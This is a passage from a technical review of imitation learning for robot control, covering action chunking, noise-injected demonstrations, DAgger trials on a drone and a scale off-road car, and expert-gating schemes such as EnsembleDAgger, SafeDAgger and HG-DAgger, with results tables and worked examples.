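Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. They trained an expert network that received the full state and always chose the same action in the same state, then used 100 of its runs as demonstrations. Executing slightly longer sequences of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action did not give the same benefit, so the improvement came from acting without feedback, not just from learning to predict further ahead.

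On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without a stabilising low-level controller, chunking failed badly. The contrast fits the theory well, although the two simulated tasks differ in many ways besides stability.

### Noise on part of the demonstrations

For machines that may be unstable, no change to the policy or the learning method is enough in the worst case, so the demonstrations themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simpler version of the noise used in DART:

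1. The expert performs a share α of the n demonstrations without noise.
2. In the others, the software adds a random disturbance to each action before the machine executes it. The disturbance is equally likely to point in any direction and never exceeds a fixed size σ.
3. In both cases, the recorded label is the action the expert intended.
4. The program trains one policy on all the data.

The engineer chooses σ before training, and the program never measures the learner's errors, so the learner has no influence on the machine.

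The theorem sets α to one half. It requires a stable combination of expert and machine, smooth dynamics, and a smooth expert and learner. For noise up to a limit that depends on how smooth they are,

squared deviation from the expert's run ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × squared training error on the mixed data.

Within that limit, doubling the noise reduces the bound to a quarter. The bound grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. If large prediction errors are also rare enough, T multiplies the fourth power of the training error instead of its square. The effect of T then fades as the policy becomes accurate, and beyond a certain number of noisy demonstrations, adding more helps little.

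The noise is also bounded, unlike the Gaussian noise in DART's comparison with cloning, so an engineer can calculate in advance how far a disturbance can push the machine at each step.

### Which states the noise has to reach

This result arises because the noise enters the machine through its controls, just as a learner's mistakes do. Near the expert's path, the machine responds to both almost like a linear system, so the noise spreads the recorded states most in the directions where mistakes would grow most.

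If no motor affects a part of the machine, neither the noise nor the learner's errors can move it, at least to a first approximation. In directions that the controls affect only weakly, errors build up slowly. The demonstrations therefore don't have to cover every possible deviation, although earlier theory seemed to require this. Curvature in the dynamics pushes some error into directions that the controls barely affect or can't reach, but this error is proportional to the square of the deviation and stays small if the learner follows the expert closely.

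The clean demonstrations are necessary because noisy runs rarely follow the expert's normal path exactly. Where the expert's behaviour curves, the actions on both sides of the path do not determine the action on it. Zhang and colleagues construct two experts that can be distinguished from a single clean run, but that any method trained only on noisy runs is likely to confuse. The resulting squared error is at least of the order of σ⁴, however long training lasts. This lower bound is most informative for machines with many controls. As they state it, the bound gives no information for a machine with four controls once there are more than seven demonstrations.

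The accuracy of the estimate also depends on whether the labels include the noise. In the opening example, the software records the intended action as the label, so one noisy step gives the gain exactly. If it recorded the executed action, with the noise included, the gain estimated from 100 steps would typically be wrong by about 0.1. Stronger noise wouldn't help because it would increase the errors in the labels as much as the deviations.

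On HalfCheetah, noise of σ = 1 changed each of the six controls, which range from −1 to 1, by about 0.4. Policies trained on the intended actions improved, while those trained on the executed actions failed badly. Stronger noise worked better, up to the level the task could tolerate. At σ = 0.5, the share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. The results were about as good as those of DAgger and DART, although Zhang and colleagues collected the data only once and never ran an unfinished policy.

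The theory assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state, which is not true of a pilot who reacts 0.3 seconds late. It also assumes that the action changes smoothly with the state, and Zhang and colleagues note that this may not hold for model predictive control (MPC). For example, a planner might pass a tree on the left from one position and on the right from a position a centimetre away. The bound is best when the noise is as strong as smoothness allows, but that much noise may be unsafe next to an obstacle.

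### Why fixed noise failed in one study and worked in another

Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise of equal strength in all directions is enough. But in Laskey and colleagues' experiments on simulated walking robots, such noise did poorly at a fixed strength, while DART did as well as DAgger. The results differ most on Humanoid, which both teams used. Zhang and colleagues found that noise equal in all directions worked reliably on it, while DAgger and DART could fall behind. They blame the poor runs of DAgger's early policies and the way DART concentrates its noise in certain directions.

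Noise strength probably explains most of this. Laskey and colleagues also tried randomly shaped noise at three strengths, and one of them worked as well as DART's noise. The new theorem predicts this pattern, since the bound grows quickly when σ is too small and no longer applies when σ is too large. A fixed strength can work well on one robot and fail on another. Zhang and colleagues tried different strengths, and mixing in clean demonstrations may also have made strong noise less harmful.

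This explanation is plausible but untested. Each team found that its own approach worked well, but neither compared the two kinds of noise over the same range of strengths and with the same share of clean runs.

The theorem does not give an engineer a value for σ, because the limit depends on constants that nobody knows for a real robot. Trying several values means collecting a set of demonstrations for each and running the finished policies, some of which may be bad. DART avoids these trials, which is an advantage on expensive hardware even if the direction of the noise matters less than Laskey and colleagues first thought. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for very dexterous work, and leave open how much repeated interaction with the expert would add.

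### A different explanation for chunking

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (August 2026) question whether compounding error is the main reason chunking helps. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, they argue that chunking mostly compensates for the policy's short memory.

A person guiding a robot arm may pause for ten steps before inserting a part. Many policies take only the latest one or two camera frames as input. The third step of the pause looks the same as the tenth in those frames, so the input doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. A policy that predicts a new action at every step may therefore stay paused forever, but one that predicts ten actions at a time and executes them all can reproduce the pause and move on.

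They tested this on four simulated tasks with diffusion policies that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions. With human demonstrations, success was highest when the robot executed several actions before taking a new observation. They then replaced the human with a scripted or trained expert whose actions depended only on information available to the policy. On all four tasks, the best policies took a new observation after every action or nearly every action. On one task, attaching a leg to a table, they gave the scripted expert hidden plans and pauses of varying length, and executing longer sequences of actions again worked better.

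Zeng and colleagues did find some support for the compounding-error explanation. With only 100 demonstrations of the table task, even the policy that copied the simpler expert did best when it executed four actions at a time. With 200 or more, it no longer did. They suggest that the result on the tool-hanging task may also reflect its small data set. Another possible cause is that its expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only the successful runs could have made the demonstrations depend on more than the current state. They did not test either suggestion on that task.

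The two papers can both be right, because the theory describes what can happen when the learner's errors grow, while Zeng and colleagues measured how much this mattered on tasks with a few hundred demonstrations. Their alternative is to give the policy more frames as input. With 1,000 demonstrations of the table task, policies with a longer memory that executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of trials. The best short-memory policy executed six at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. With 500 trials each, a difference this small could be due to chance.

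They also tried two tasks on real robot arms, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight plastic bag:

| Frames the policy sees | Actions executed before looking again | Success with the pill | Success with the paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. The gap between the best long-memory policy and the best short-memory one is only three trials for the pill and one for the slip. The stronger pattern is that on both tasks, longer sequences helped the policies with two frames and hurt those with eight.

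More memory and longer sequences both work with expert-only execution, since neither requires the learner to act during training. They differ in how the finished policy handles surprises. Zeng and colleagues report that leading systems act for as long as half a second to a second without new observations. An arm over a table may tolerate that, but a drone flying at 6 m/s, as in PLATO's canyon flights, would travel three to six metres in that time.

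Zeng and colleagues also tried noisy demonstrations on the table task. Moderate noise raised success in some settings but did not clearly reduce the need for long sequences. They do not consider this a clean test, partly because noise and chunking interfere with each other. In the opening example, suppose the expert is at x = 0 and the software pushes the machine to 0.1. The recorded labels are then 0, −0.12 and −0.036, although an undisturbed expert would have chosen 0 three times. A policy that learns to predict all three actions from x = 0 learns to correct a push that has not happened yet and may never happen.

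## A drone and a car controlled by partially trained policies

DAgger gets its recovery examples by letting the learner make mistakes on the machine. Ross and colleagues did this with a small drone in a forest, and a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology did it with a 22-kilogram car on a dirt track. In both projects, a person stood by to stop the learner.

### Three rounds among trees

The drone was a Parrot ARDrone, a cheap quadrotor about 30 centimetres across. Its built-in controller kept it level, so a bad sideways command from the learner could steer it into a tree but was unlikely to flip it over.

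The team first tried the method indoors, among plastic trees, at 0.35 m/s. They used the same 11 arrangements of up to two obstacles in each of three rounds. The pilot had to intervene less often as training went on, and not at all after the third round. Because the policy was trained on these same arrangements, the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in new ones.

Outdoors, Ross and colleagues trained one controller in a park and another in dense forest, again over three rounds. The table shows how far the drone flew per failure after the third round.

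| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | One per 12 × 12 m | One per 3 × 3 m |
| Forward speed | About 1 m/s | About 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Test flights | 800 m | 400 m |
| Drone's distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, leaving out branches, leaves and obstacles outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Pilot's distance per failure | No failure in over 220 m | About 80 m |

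At these speeds, the training flights took about half an hour in total. The finished controllers failed about once every 50 seconds in the park and once every 27 seconds in the forest. In a separate area with slightly more trees than the park, the drone flew 100 metres without crashing, the limit of its radio link.

In the forest, the second-round controller performed slightly worse than the first and failed more often to avoid trees, both thin and large. The third-round controller was much better. DAgger's guarantee allows for such uneven progress because it applies to at least one policy in the sequence, not necessarily to every one.

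Many of the drone's failures had little to do with whether a person or the policy flew during training. In the park, 29.3% of failures happened because the camera's view was too narrow, and 31.7% involved obstacles that were hard to see, such as branches and leaves. In a typical narrow-view failure, the drone turned away from one tree, then hit it sideways while avoiding another. More on-policy data can't fix this, because the first tree is no longer in the image. Ross and colleagues suggest giving the controller a short memory or the drone a camera with a wider view.

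The flights also don't separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of more data. The first-round controller came from behaviour cloning, and the training set grew with every later round, but the team did not train a controller on an equal distance flown by the pilot alone. The learner's own flights plausibly helped, because the pilot's recordings lacked hard turns close to a tree, but nobody measured by how much.

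### Steering a drone that does not respond

After the first round, the pilot's joystick no longer moved the drone, which made labelling harder. Without seeing the drone respond, a pilot can still tell whether to turn left or right but has trouble judging how hard to turn. This pilot often turned too far, and Ross and colleagues warn that performance drops quickly if the learner copies such commands.

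The pilot also had to react to whatever the learner did. If the drone suddenly swung towards a tree, the correct label changed at once, but the pilot's hand followed a moment later. If the pilot takes 0.3 seconds to react, a drone flying at 1.5 m/s travels 45 centimetres before the pilot corrects the label.

To help with the first problem, the team drew a line on the video that moved with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would have gone. For the second, they let the pilot label the recording as it played at a third of normal speed, which cuts the 45 centimetres in the example to 15. Faster flight would need a slower replay.

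The team kept the drone on a light tether outdoors for safety. Whenever the pilot took over, the data excluded the states that would have followed, so it covered only what the learner did in relative safety. Ross and colleagues argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if some controller of the chosen type can stay within that safe region.

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) objects that the human in this experiment never has direct control, so nothing guarantees safety. The objection applies only to the time before each takeover, when the pilot's commands were recorded but not carried out. The paper also criticises the labels, because a person watching a replay may not distinguish a slight correction from a sharp turn.

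### A planner teaches a camera policy to drive

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) used a planner as the expert, which avoids the problem of reaction time. The AutoRally car is a one-fifth-scale off-road vehicle about a metre long. The planner used MPC to plan two seconds ahead and chose steering and throttle 50 times a second. It needed a satellite positioning receiver and an inertial sensor that together cost more than $6,000.

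The learner was a neural network with about 10 million parameters. It received one camera image and the wheel speeds, from sensors that cost less than $500. The task was to drive around a dirt oval about 30 metres long and 3 metres wide for one minute, at a target speed of 7.5 m/s.

The team considered ordinary reinforcement learning too dangerous because a single poor decision could cause damage to the car that takes weeks to repair. Even so, they let the learner share control during training.

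The planner first drove alone for one minute, and the program trained a policy on the 3,000 recorded steps. Three more one-minute drives followed, and the program retrained the policy after each. The probability that the planner acted at each step, DAgger's β, was 60% in the first of these drives, 36% in the second and about 21% in the third.

For comparison, Pan and colleagues trained other policies on equal amounts of data from the planner driving alone. Each figure below is the average of three test drives.

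| Training data | Average speed | Top speed | Share of the minute completed | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, planner only | 4.97 m/s | 5.51 m/s | 100% | 0.092 |
| 2 minutes, planner only | 6.02 m/s | 8.18 m/s | 51% | 0.162 |
| 3 minutes, planner only | 5.79 m/s | 7.78 m/s | 53% | 0.193 |
| 4 minutes, planner only | 5.95 m/s | 8.01 m/s | 69% | 0.125 |
| 2 minutes, 1 with shared control | 6.02 m/s | 7.88 m/s | 100% | 0.112 |
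| 3 minutes, 2 with shared control | 5.89 m/s | 8.02 m/s | 100% | 0.095 |
| 4 minutes, 3 with shared control | 6.07 m/s | 8.06 m/s | 100% | 0.073 |

The planner averaged 6.05 m/s. Steering error is the average difference between the policy's steering and the planner's in the states the policy reached.

With two to four minutes of data, the policies trained with shared control completed all nine test drives. The averages imply that at least five of the nine drives by policies trained with the planner alone ended early. Those policies tended to crash in one corner of the track, which had few examples in the planner's recordings. Both groups drove at nearly the same speed, so the shared-control policies didn't do better just by driving more cautiously.

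The policy in the first row, trained on one minute of planner data, steered well but used the throttle badly. It stayed on the track because it drove about 1 m/s slower than the others. Anyone who measured only completion would have concluded that more data made the policy worse.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a different task, in which a robot retrieves an object from clutter. Behaviour cloning on 26,373 labels gave 66.7% success, while the same number of labels from a data set that included the learner's own states gave 87.8%. Behaviour cloning with more than four times as many labels reached only 78.8%, so the quantity of data can't explain the difference.

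### How much the learner drove

The learner rarely controlled the car for long. Even in the last training drive, the planner chose about 11 of the 50 actions in each second, and the learner kept control for less than a tenth of a second at a time, on average. It would keep control for a full second in only about one such drive in 300.

Pan and colleagues explain why this worked by citing a later analysis, in which keeping some expert control is enough to make the sequence of policies converge. DAgger's original guarantee does not explain it, because on a 3,000-step drive the guarantee becomes useful only once the probability of using the planner falls below 1 in 3,000.

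The learner's brief errors may have worked much like the disturbances in DART. They pushed the car slightly off course, and the planner corrected it within a fraction of a second. Unlike random noise, these errors depended on the camera image and could keep pushing the car in the same direction. The team did not compare shared control with noise injection, so the experiment does not show whether suitable disturbances to the planner's controls would have produced an equally good policy without the learner controlling the car.

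The policies that shared control were also better than one might expect of partially trained policies. The first was the slow policy from the top row of the table, and the next two were trained with one and two minutes of shared control. When tested alone, all three completed every drive. The team could not have known this beforehand, and a worse first policy might have made the same procedure much more dangerous.

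### Two ways to bound the extra cost

Pan and colleagues also adapted DAgger's theory to continuous actions. Their version uses the size of each error, not just whether one occurred. Let C be the most that the cost of the rest of a run can rise when one action changes by one unit. They derive two bounds, whose main terms are

extra cost ≤ C if the expert finishes the run × total action error in the learner's states,

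extra cost ≤ C if the learner finishes the run × total action error in the expert's states.

The first is the continuous counterpart of DAgger's uεT bound, with C in place of the recovery constant u.

In the second bound, the expert has driven up to the present step and the learner has to handle what follows. If the learner can't recover, C can be as large as the number of remaining steps, and the extra cost can grow with T². Expert-only recordings control the total action error in this bound, but they may not keep C small.

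The first bound still requires an expert that can recover from any small error, which may be impossible for a fast car already about to hit the edge of the track. The full argument also assumes a linear policy, so it doesn't strictly cover a network with 10 million parameters, but it does explain why a planner suits DAgger better than a person. Pan and colleagues warn that on-policy training with human labels can be as bad as behaviour cloning, because a driver on loose dirt depends on feeling how the car responds.

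### Human labels on a learner's runs

A year before DART, in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), Laskey, Chuck and colleagues tested how well people label a learner's actions. Ten students who were familiar with robotics but not with the training methods taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four.

Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and separately labeled 40 of the learner's runs, in an order that varied between students. To label a run, they watched a video at half speed and used a mouse to indicate what the arm should have done. Each resulting policy therefore trained on 60 runs, and the team tested it from 30 new starting positions.

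With the same amount of data, policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained partly on labelled learner runs.

Laskey and colleagues found two likely reasons. The learner pushed the arm into positions from which it had to back up or change direction sharply, and such movements are harder to learn than the direct pushes people normally made. On held-out runs, the policies trained with learner runs extended the arm with an average error of 3.4 millimetres, compared with 2.1 millimetres for the others. Each policy was tested on runs collected in the same way as its training runs, so part of the gap reflects harder test states.

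The labels were also poor. Five of the students performed the task again with the controller and then tried to reproduce their own actions in the labelling program. The correlation between the two sets of actions was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension, which means that one set of extension actions accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The students were labelling states they had just passed through, so unfamiliar situations can't explain the mismatch. Part of it may come from using a mouse instead of a game controller, but the study did not test this separately.

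Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that labelling during the run has its own problems, because people steer by watching how a machine responds. If the learner always acts, the person's commands have no effect. If control switches back and forth, the machine responds to the person only some of the time, which feels like a delay and can make a driver overcorrect.

Kelly and colleagues found that DAgger policies trained on human labels in a driving simulation became less stable in later rounds, as the human's share of control fell. The researchers suspect that the labels got worse, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the policies' driving and not the labels.

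### When the on-policy advantage disappears

On-policy data can fail to help for reasons other than poor labels. Laskey and colleagues also used a perfect computed expert in 100 simulated grid worlds, each 15 by 15 squares. The learner had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares.

On-policy data gave clearly better results with a linear policy, which couldn't reproduce the expert's behaviour. The advantage disappeared with deep decision trees, which were able to reproduce it, and both methods approached the expert's performance at the same rate. Replacing 30% of the labels with random ones slowed both methods by a similar amount.

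This result depends on the randomness in the grid worlds, where each move had a 16% chance of ending on a neighbouring square other than the intended one. The expert therefore went off course regularly and demonstrated how to recover, much as it would with noise injection. On a machine that follows commands precisely, expert recordings may contain hardly any recoveries for a more flexible policy to learn from.

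On-policy data can even prevent a simple policy from learning the right behaviour. In another simulation, the expert moved a light object to a target. In a region away from the normal route, the object became four times as heavy and needed different control. The expert never entered that region, so a linear policy trained on the expert's runs learned the task. With on-policy data, the learner entered the heavy region, so a single linear policy had to fit both kinds of control.

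Laskey and colleagues also construct a case in which unlimited on-policy data doesn't help. Each run has three junctions, and a policy can only turn left at all of them or right at all of them. An attempt to go left at the first junction slips to the right a quarter of the time. The expert tries to go left at the first junction, then goes left twice more if it is on the left branch, or right twice if it is on the right branch.

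Always turning left is the better policy, averaging half a mistake per run instead of one. But suppose training starts with a single demonstration that happens to slip. Its labels are left, right and right, so the program chooses the policy that always turns right. Every later run goes down the right branch and receives the same three labels, so the program never finds the better policy.

This happens with probability 1/4 after one initial demonstration, but only about 1/2,400 after ten. The case doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares policies on the states the learner visited, because turning right is the better choice on the right branch. A laboratory using DAgger can make such failures less likely by collecting more expert demonstrations before the learner acts.

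The off-road car's network was flexible enough to copy the planner fairly well, yet on-policy data still helped a lot. But four minutes of driving is very little data, and Laskey and colleagues expect flexible policies to catch up only when demonstrations are plentiful. The planner also labeled every state consistently. Together these differences probably explain most of the disagreement between the two studies.

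### The risks each team accepted

Neither the drone nor the car could do much damage compared with a full-size car. The 420-gram drone at 1.5 m/s has about half a joule of kinetic energy, roughly that of an apple after a fall of half a metre. The 22-kilogram car at 8 m/s has about 700 joules, enough to break parts or hurt someone. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules.

Pan and colleagues first tested their software in a simulator. They lined their track with soft plastic tubes that moved when the car hit them. Someone with a radio transmitter could override the software, and a stop button could disable the car. When a training drive was about to end in a crash, they stopped the car and discarded the recording.

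Discarding those drives without reporting how many there were makes the training record look safer than it was. Discarding them also removes the states where a correction would have been most valuable. Ross and colleagues similarly don't separate collisions from takeovers in their failure figures for the drone. Both studies support the claim that on-policy training can work on real hardware, but neither gives a crash rate that another laboratory could use to estimate repair costs.

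*A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used a one-tenth-scale race car but still trained every policy in simulation for safety. On a real track at 3 m/s, the policy from behaviour cloning travelled 6.44 metres and the one from DAgger 8.49 metres. Two methods in which the expert took over when the learner's action differed too much from the expert's reached about 38 metres. On-policy data from simulation helped little by itself here, perhaps because the real floor and sensor readings differed from the simulated ones.

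A full-size car needs stronger protection. Kelly and colleagues trained policies on a real MG GS, a sport utility vehicle, but the parked cars it had to avoid existed only in software, so hitting one did no damage. A safety driver sat ready to intervene, while a second person supplied the expert's actions through a separate steering wheel and pedals. Simulating the parked cars was fairly easy because the policy received distances to the obstacles as numbers. A policy that used camera images would have needed the cars drawn into them.

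People still let partially trained policies control robots that handle household objects. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes a robot that learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket while a person corrected its attempts. Average progress through the two tasks rose from 6.82% to 50.68% after one round of corrections and 79.77% after two. The first policy had learned only from demonstrations by people, so some of the gain may come from adding the first recordings of the robot itself. The experiment did not compare the corrections with an equal number of new demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot throughout.

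A supervisor can protect a machine only if there is time to act. The forest drone travelled 45 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, which usually left the pilot some room to intervene. At 6 m/s, the speed of PLATO's simulated canyon flights, a drone would travel 1.8 metres during the same delay.

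## Letting the policy act only when a check allows it

In the drone and car projects, a person had to notice danger and take over from the learner. A program can do this instead by checking at every control step whether the learner may act. The expert takes control whenever the check fails, but the learner still reaches some states by itself, which produces on-policy data.

### Two thresholds in EnsembleDAgger

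*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses an ensemble as the learner, meaning several neural networks trained on the same data. In states similar to the training data, the networks usually output similar actions. In other states, the data doesn't force them to agree, so the spread of their actions is a rough measure of how unfamiliar a state is.

The learner's action is the average of the networks' actions. The machine carries it out only if it passes two tests:

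- **Discrepancy.** The squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's is no more than a threshold τ.
- **Doubt.** The variance of the networks' actions is no more than a threshold χ.

If either test fails, the expert acts. In both cases, the program stores the expert's action as the label.

Suppose five networks control a drone's sideways velocity, and the expert would move right at 1 m/s. With τ = 0.04 and χ = 0.01, the learner's action may differ from the expert's by up to 0.2 m/s, and the networks' actions may have a standard deviation of up to 0.1 m/s.

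| Actions of the five networks (m/s) | Squared difference from the expert | Variance | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Learner, at 0.9 m/s |
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | 0 | 0.32 | Expert, because doubt is too high |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.001 | Expert, because the discrepancy is too large |
| −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Expert, for both reasons |

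In the second row, the average is correct only by luck and could be very different a few centimetres further on. In the third row, the networks output similar turns, all too weak.

Ideally, a gate would allow large errors in open space and only small ones near an obstacle. EnsembleDAgger has no map, so Menda and colleagues assume that the expert keeps its distance from danger and that familiar states are therefore fairly safe. They acknowledge that this assumption fails where the expert regularly has to pass close to danger. A drone that often flies through a narrow gap will collect plenty of data in the gap, so doubt will be low even though small errors there can be dangerous.

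### Tests on a pendulum and a simulated runner

Menda and colleagues first tested each rule alone on a simulated pendulum. The expert was a formula that steadied the pendulum using a motor of limited strength, so even the expert could not recover from some states. A training run counted as a failure if it entered one of those states. They repeated the six-round training process 30 times for each threshold.

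The doubt rule with χ = 0.001 had no failures in 180 runs (six rounds, repeated 30 times). If the runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7% per run, which could be too high on an expensive machine. The discrepancy rule had some failures with τ = 0.1 and fewer with τ = 0.05, but the stricter setting also produced worse policies.

Another test used thresholds that let the learner act in the same share of all possible states under both rules. The doubt rule let the learner act mainly near states the expert had already labelled. The discrepancy rule let it act in scattered areas, some dangerous, where the learner's action happened to match the expert's. The discrepancy rule also rarely let the learner move away from the expert's path, so the data were little more useful than data from behaviour cloning.

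On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the team used five networks and seven rounds. They had no direct measure of safety, so in its place they used the score of the runs in which the expert and learner shared control. For a given loss in that score, the doubt rule produced a better policy than the discrepancy rule. Combining the rules always made the shared runs score higher than either rule alone, but improved the learner only slightly, and only at one of the five pairs of thresholds.

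The discrepancy test still limits how far the executed action can be from the expert's, an advantage that the score doesn't measure. Take the earlier machine x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), with an expert that chooses u = −1.2x. If τ = 0.01, the executed action differs from the expert's by at most 0.1, so the next deviation is at most 0.3 times the current one plus 0.1. The deviation then settles below about 0.15, however bad the learner is. An engineer can make the same calculation for any machine with known dynamics if the expert supplies its true action at every step.

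This protection can fail on the pendulum. With τ = 0.05, the learner's motor command could be wrong by 0.22, when the motor's limit was 1. Near the edge of the region where the expert can recover, the expert has no spare motor strength to correct such an error.

### Classifiers, dropout and human gates

A human expert can't easily supply an action at every step while the learner is driving. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) therefore introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict whether the learner's steering differs too much from the expert's. The learner drives only when the classifier predicts that the difference is small enough. Steering ranged from −1 to 1, and the threshold for the squared difference was 0.0025, which allows an error of up to 0.05. SafeDAgger adds only the states that the classifier rejects to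 the training data.

The SafeDAgger experiments used a car-racing simulator, with a program that had full information about the road and traffic as the expert. A policy trained by cloning completed every test lap when the classifier could hand control to the expert, which drove about 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy completed the laps without the expert. It also learned faster than a policy trained with DAgger.

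The classifier took its input from the driving network's last image-processing layer. Zhang and Cho expected the classifier to be more reliable than the policy because it had extra training examples and an easier task. But if the layer they share fails to pick up an obstacle, both the policy and the classifier lack that information.

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) measures uncertainty with a single network by running it many times on the same observation, each time switching off a random selection of its units. The learner acts if a large enough share of the resulting actions lies close to the expert's action. Otherwise, the expert acts. On HalfCheetah, at least 60% of the actions had to lie within a distance of 0.3 from the expert's.

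In their simulations, shared control under this rule scored about as well as the expert alone, and the learner improved about as fast as with other versions of DAgger. This held even when they added noise to the learner's observations. But they chose the thresholds by trying many combinations, which is harmless in a simulator but could crash a real machine several times.

Kelly and colleagues point out that two controllers that are stable separately can be unstable when control alternates between them, so a gate that switches too often can destabilize the machine. For example, suppose a machine has two deviations, x and y. At each step, the learner changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), while the expert changes it to (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. If they take turns starting from (1, 0), with the expert first, the deviations become (0, 2), then (4, 0),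 then (0, 8).

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of handovers by changing SafeDAgger's rule for returning control to the learner. It keeps SafeDAgger's classifier for calling the expert. While the expert is acting, the program can directly measure the difference between the expert's and learner's actions, and it returns control only when this difference falls below a second, lower threshold. This avoids rapid switching between expert and learner. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions to produce more examples of recovery.

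If each handover takes as long as five actions, ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 handovers and take 120 units of time. Two interventions of ten actions each take only 40 units, although the expert performs 20 actions in both cases. On three simulated robots, LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer handovers than SafeDAgger. On one of the robots, LazyDAgger needed many more expert actions, so it saved time overall only if a handover took longer than about 7.6 actions.

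Hoque and colleagues also tested the gates on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. They trained the policy by cloning and did not update it during these trials, so the test shows how well the gates work after training. With no gate, the robot succeeded in none of 10 trials. It succeeded in 2 with SafeDAgger's rule and in 8 with LazyDAgger's. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the gate left the robot in control when its action was far from the human's. SafeDAgger's rule failed this way three times.

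In Kelly and colleagues' car experiments with HG-DAgger, the human expert took control by turning the steering wheel and kept it until pressing a button. Only the expert's actions during these interventions went into the data, so the expert always felt the car respond while providing labels.

The learner was an ensemble, and the software recorded its doubt at every takeover. The average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers became a threshold for judging the finished policy. EnsembleDAgger had left open how to set such a threshold. In simulation, the policy collided about once every 1,650 metres when it started in states below the threshold, and about once every 130 metres when it started above it. Doubt was therefore a useful indicator of risk, but low doubt did not rule out a collision.

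On the real car, the finished HG-DAgger policy never hit a simulated parked car or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The tests of the DAgger and cloned policies covered only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues caution that the data were too few for firm conclusions. The results also don't show how often the car came close to an accident during training.

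The table compares what the gates require from the expert and how far the researchers tested them.

| Method | Who or what decides | Expert's action needed while the learner acts | Tested on a real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Trained classifier | No | Only after training |
| DropoutDAgger | Threshold on repeated outputs of one network | Yes | No |
| EnsembleDAgger | Thresholds on discrepancy and doubt | Yes | No |
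| LazyDAgger | Classifier calls the expert, measured difference returns control | No | Only after training |
| HG-DAgger | Watching human | No, but the human must pay attention | Yes |

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a later method by the same group as LazyDAgger, lets the user set a budget of human interventions. The robot asks for help in states that are new to it or in which it estimates that it's unlikely to finish the task. A budget makes sense for a robot that can wait or fail harmlessly, but it is harder to justify for a vehicle, because the number of dangerous situations doesn't depend on the budget.

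### Blending two actions

Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, combined the two actions instead of choosing one. The machine executes

k × supervisor's action + (1 − k) × learner's action,

where k starts at 1 and falls as training progresses. The supervisor is an existing controller that may be imperfect. The learner copies it at first but also learns from rewards, so it can eventually do better.

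Suppose the supervisor would move at +1 m/s and the learner at −1 m/s. When the supervisor's weight, k, is 0.9, the machine moves at 0.8 m/s. If k drops to 0.8, the speed falls to 0.6 m/s although neither controller has changed. To prevent such jumps, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network, the pioneer, for the next value of k, and it replaces the learner when k changes. In this example, the pioneer would learn to output 0, which keeps the speed at 0.8 m/s because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

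In a simulated moon-landing game, k was lowered by 6% every four landings. Without the pioneer, performance dropped sharply once k fell below 0.47, after about 50 landings. With the pioneer, it stayed much steadier. In another test, a weak supervisor crashed 54 times in 300 landings when it acted alone, while the blend crashed 23 times. Giving the learner some influence can therefore be safer than letting a weak supervisor act alone, at least in this simulation. In a pendulum task, the blend was only slightly better than a weak supervisor.

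Blending does not check the situation, since k is the same beside a tree as in an open field. The average of two safe actions can also be unsafe. If the supervisor would pass a tree on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, the average could steer into the tree. PLATO also averages actions in the simplified example, but it gives the planner more weight near an obstacle.

### Overriding an action unless a safe fallback remains

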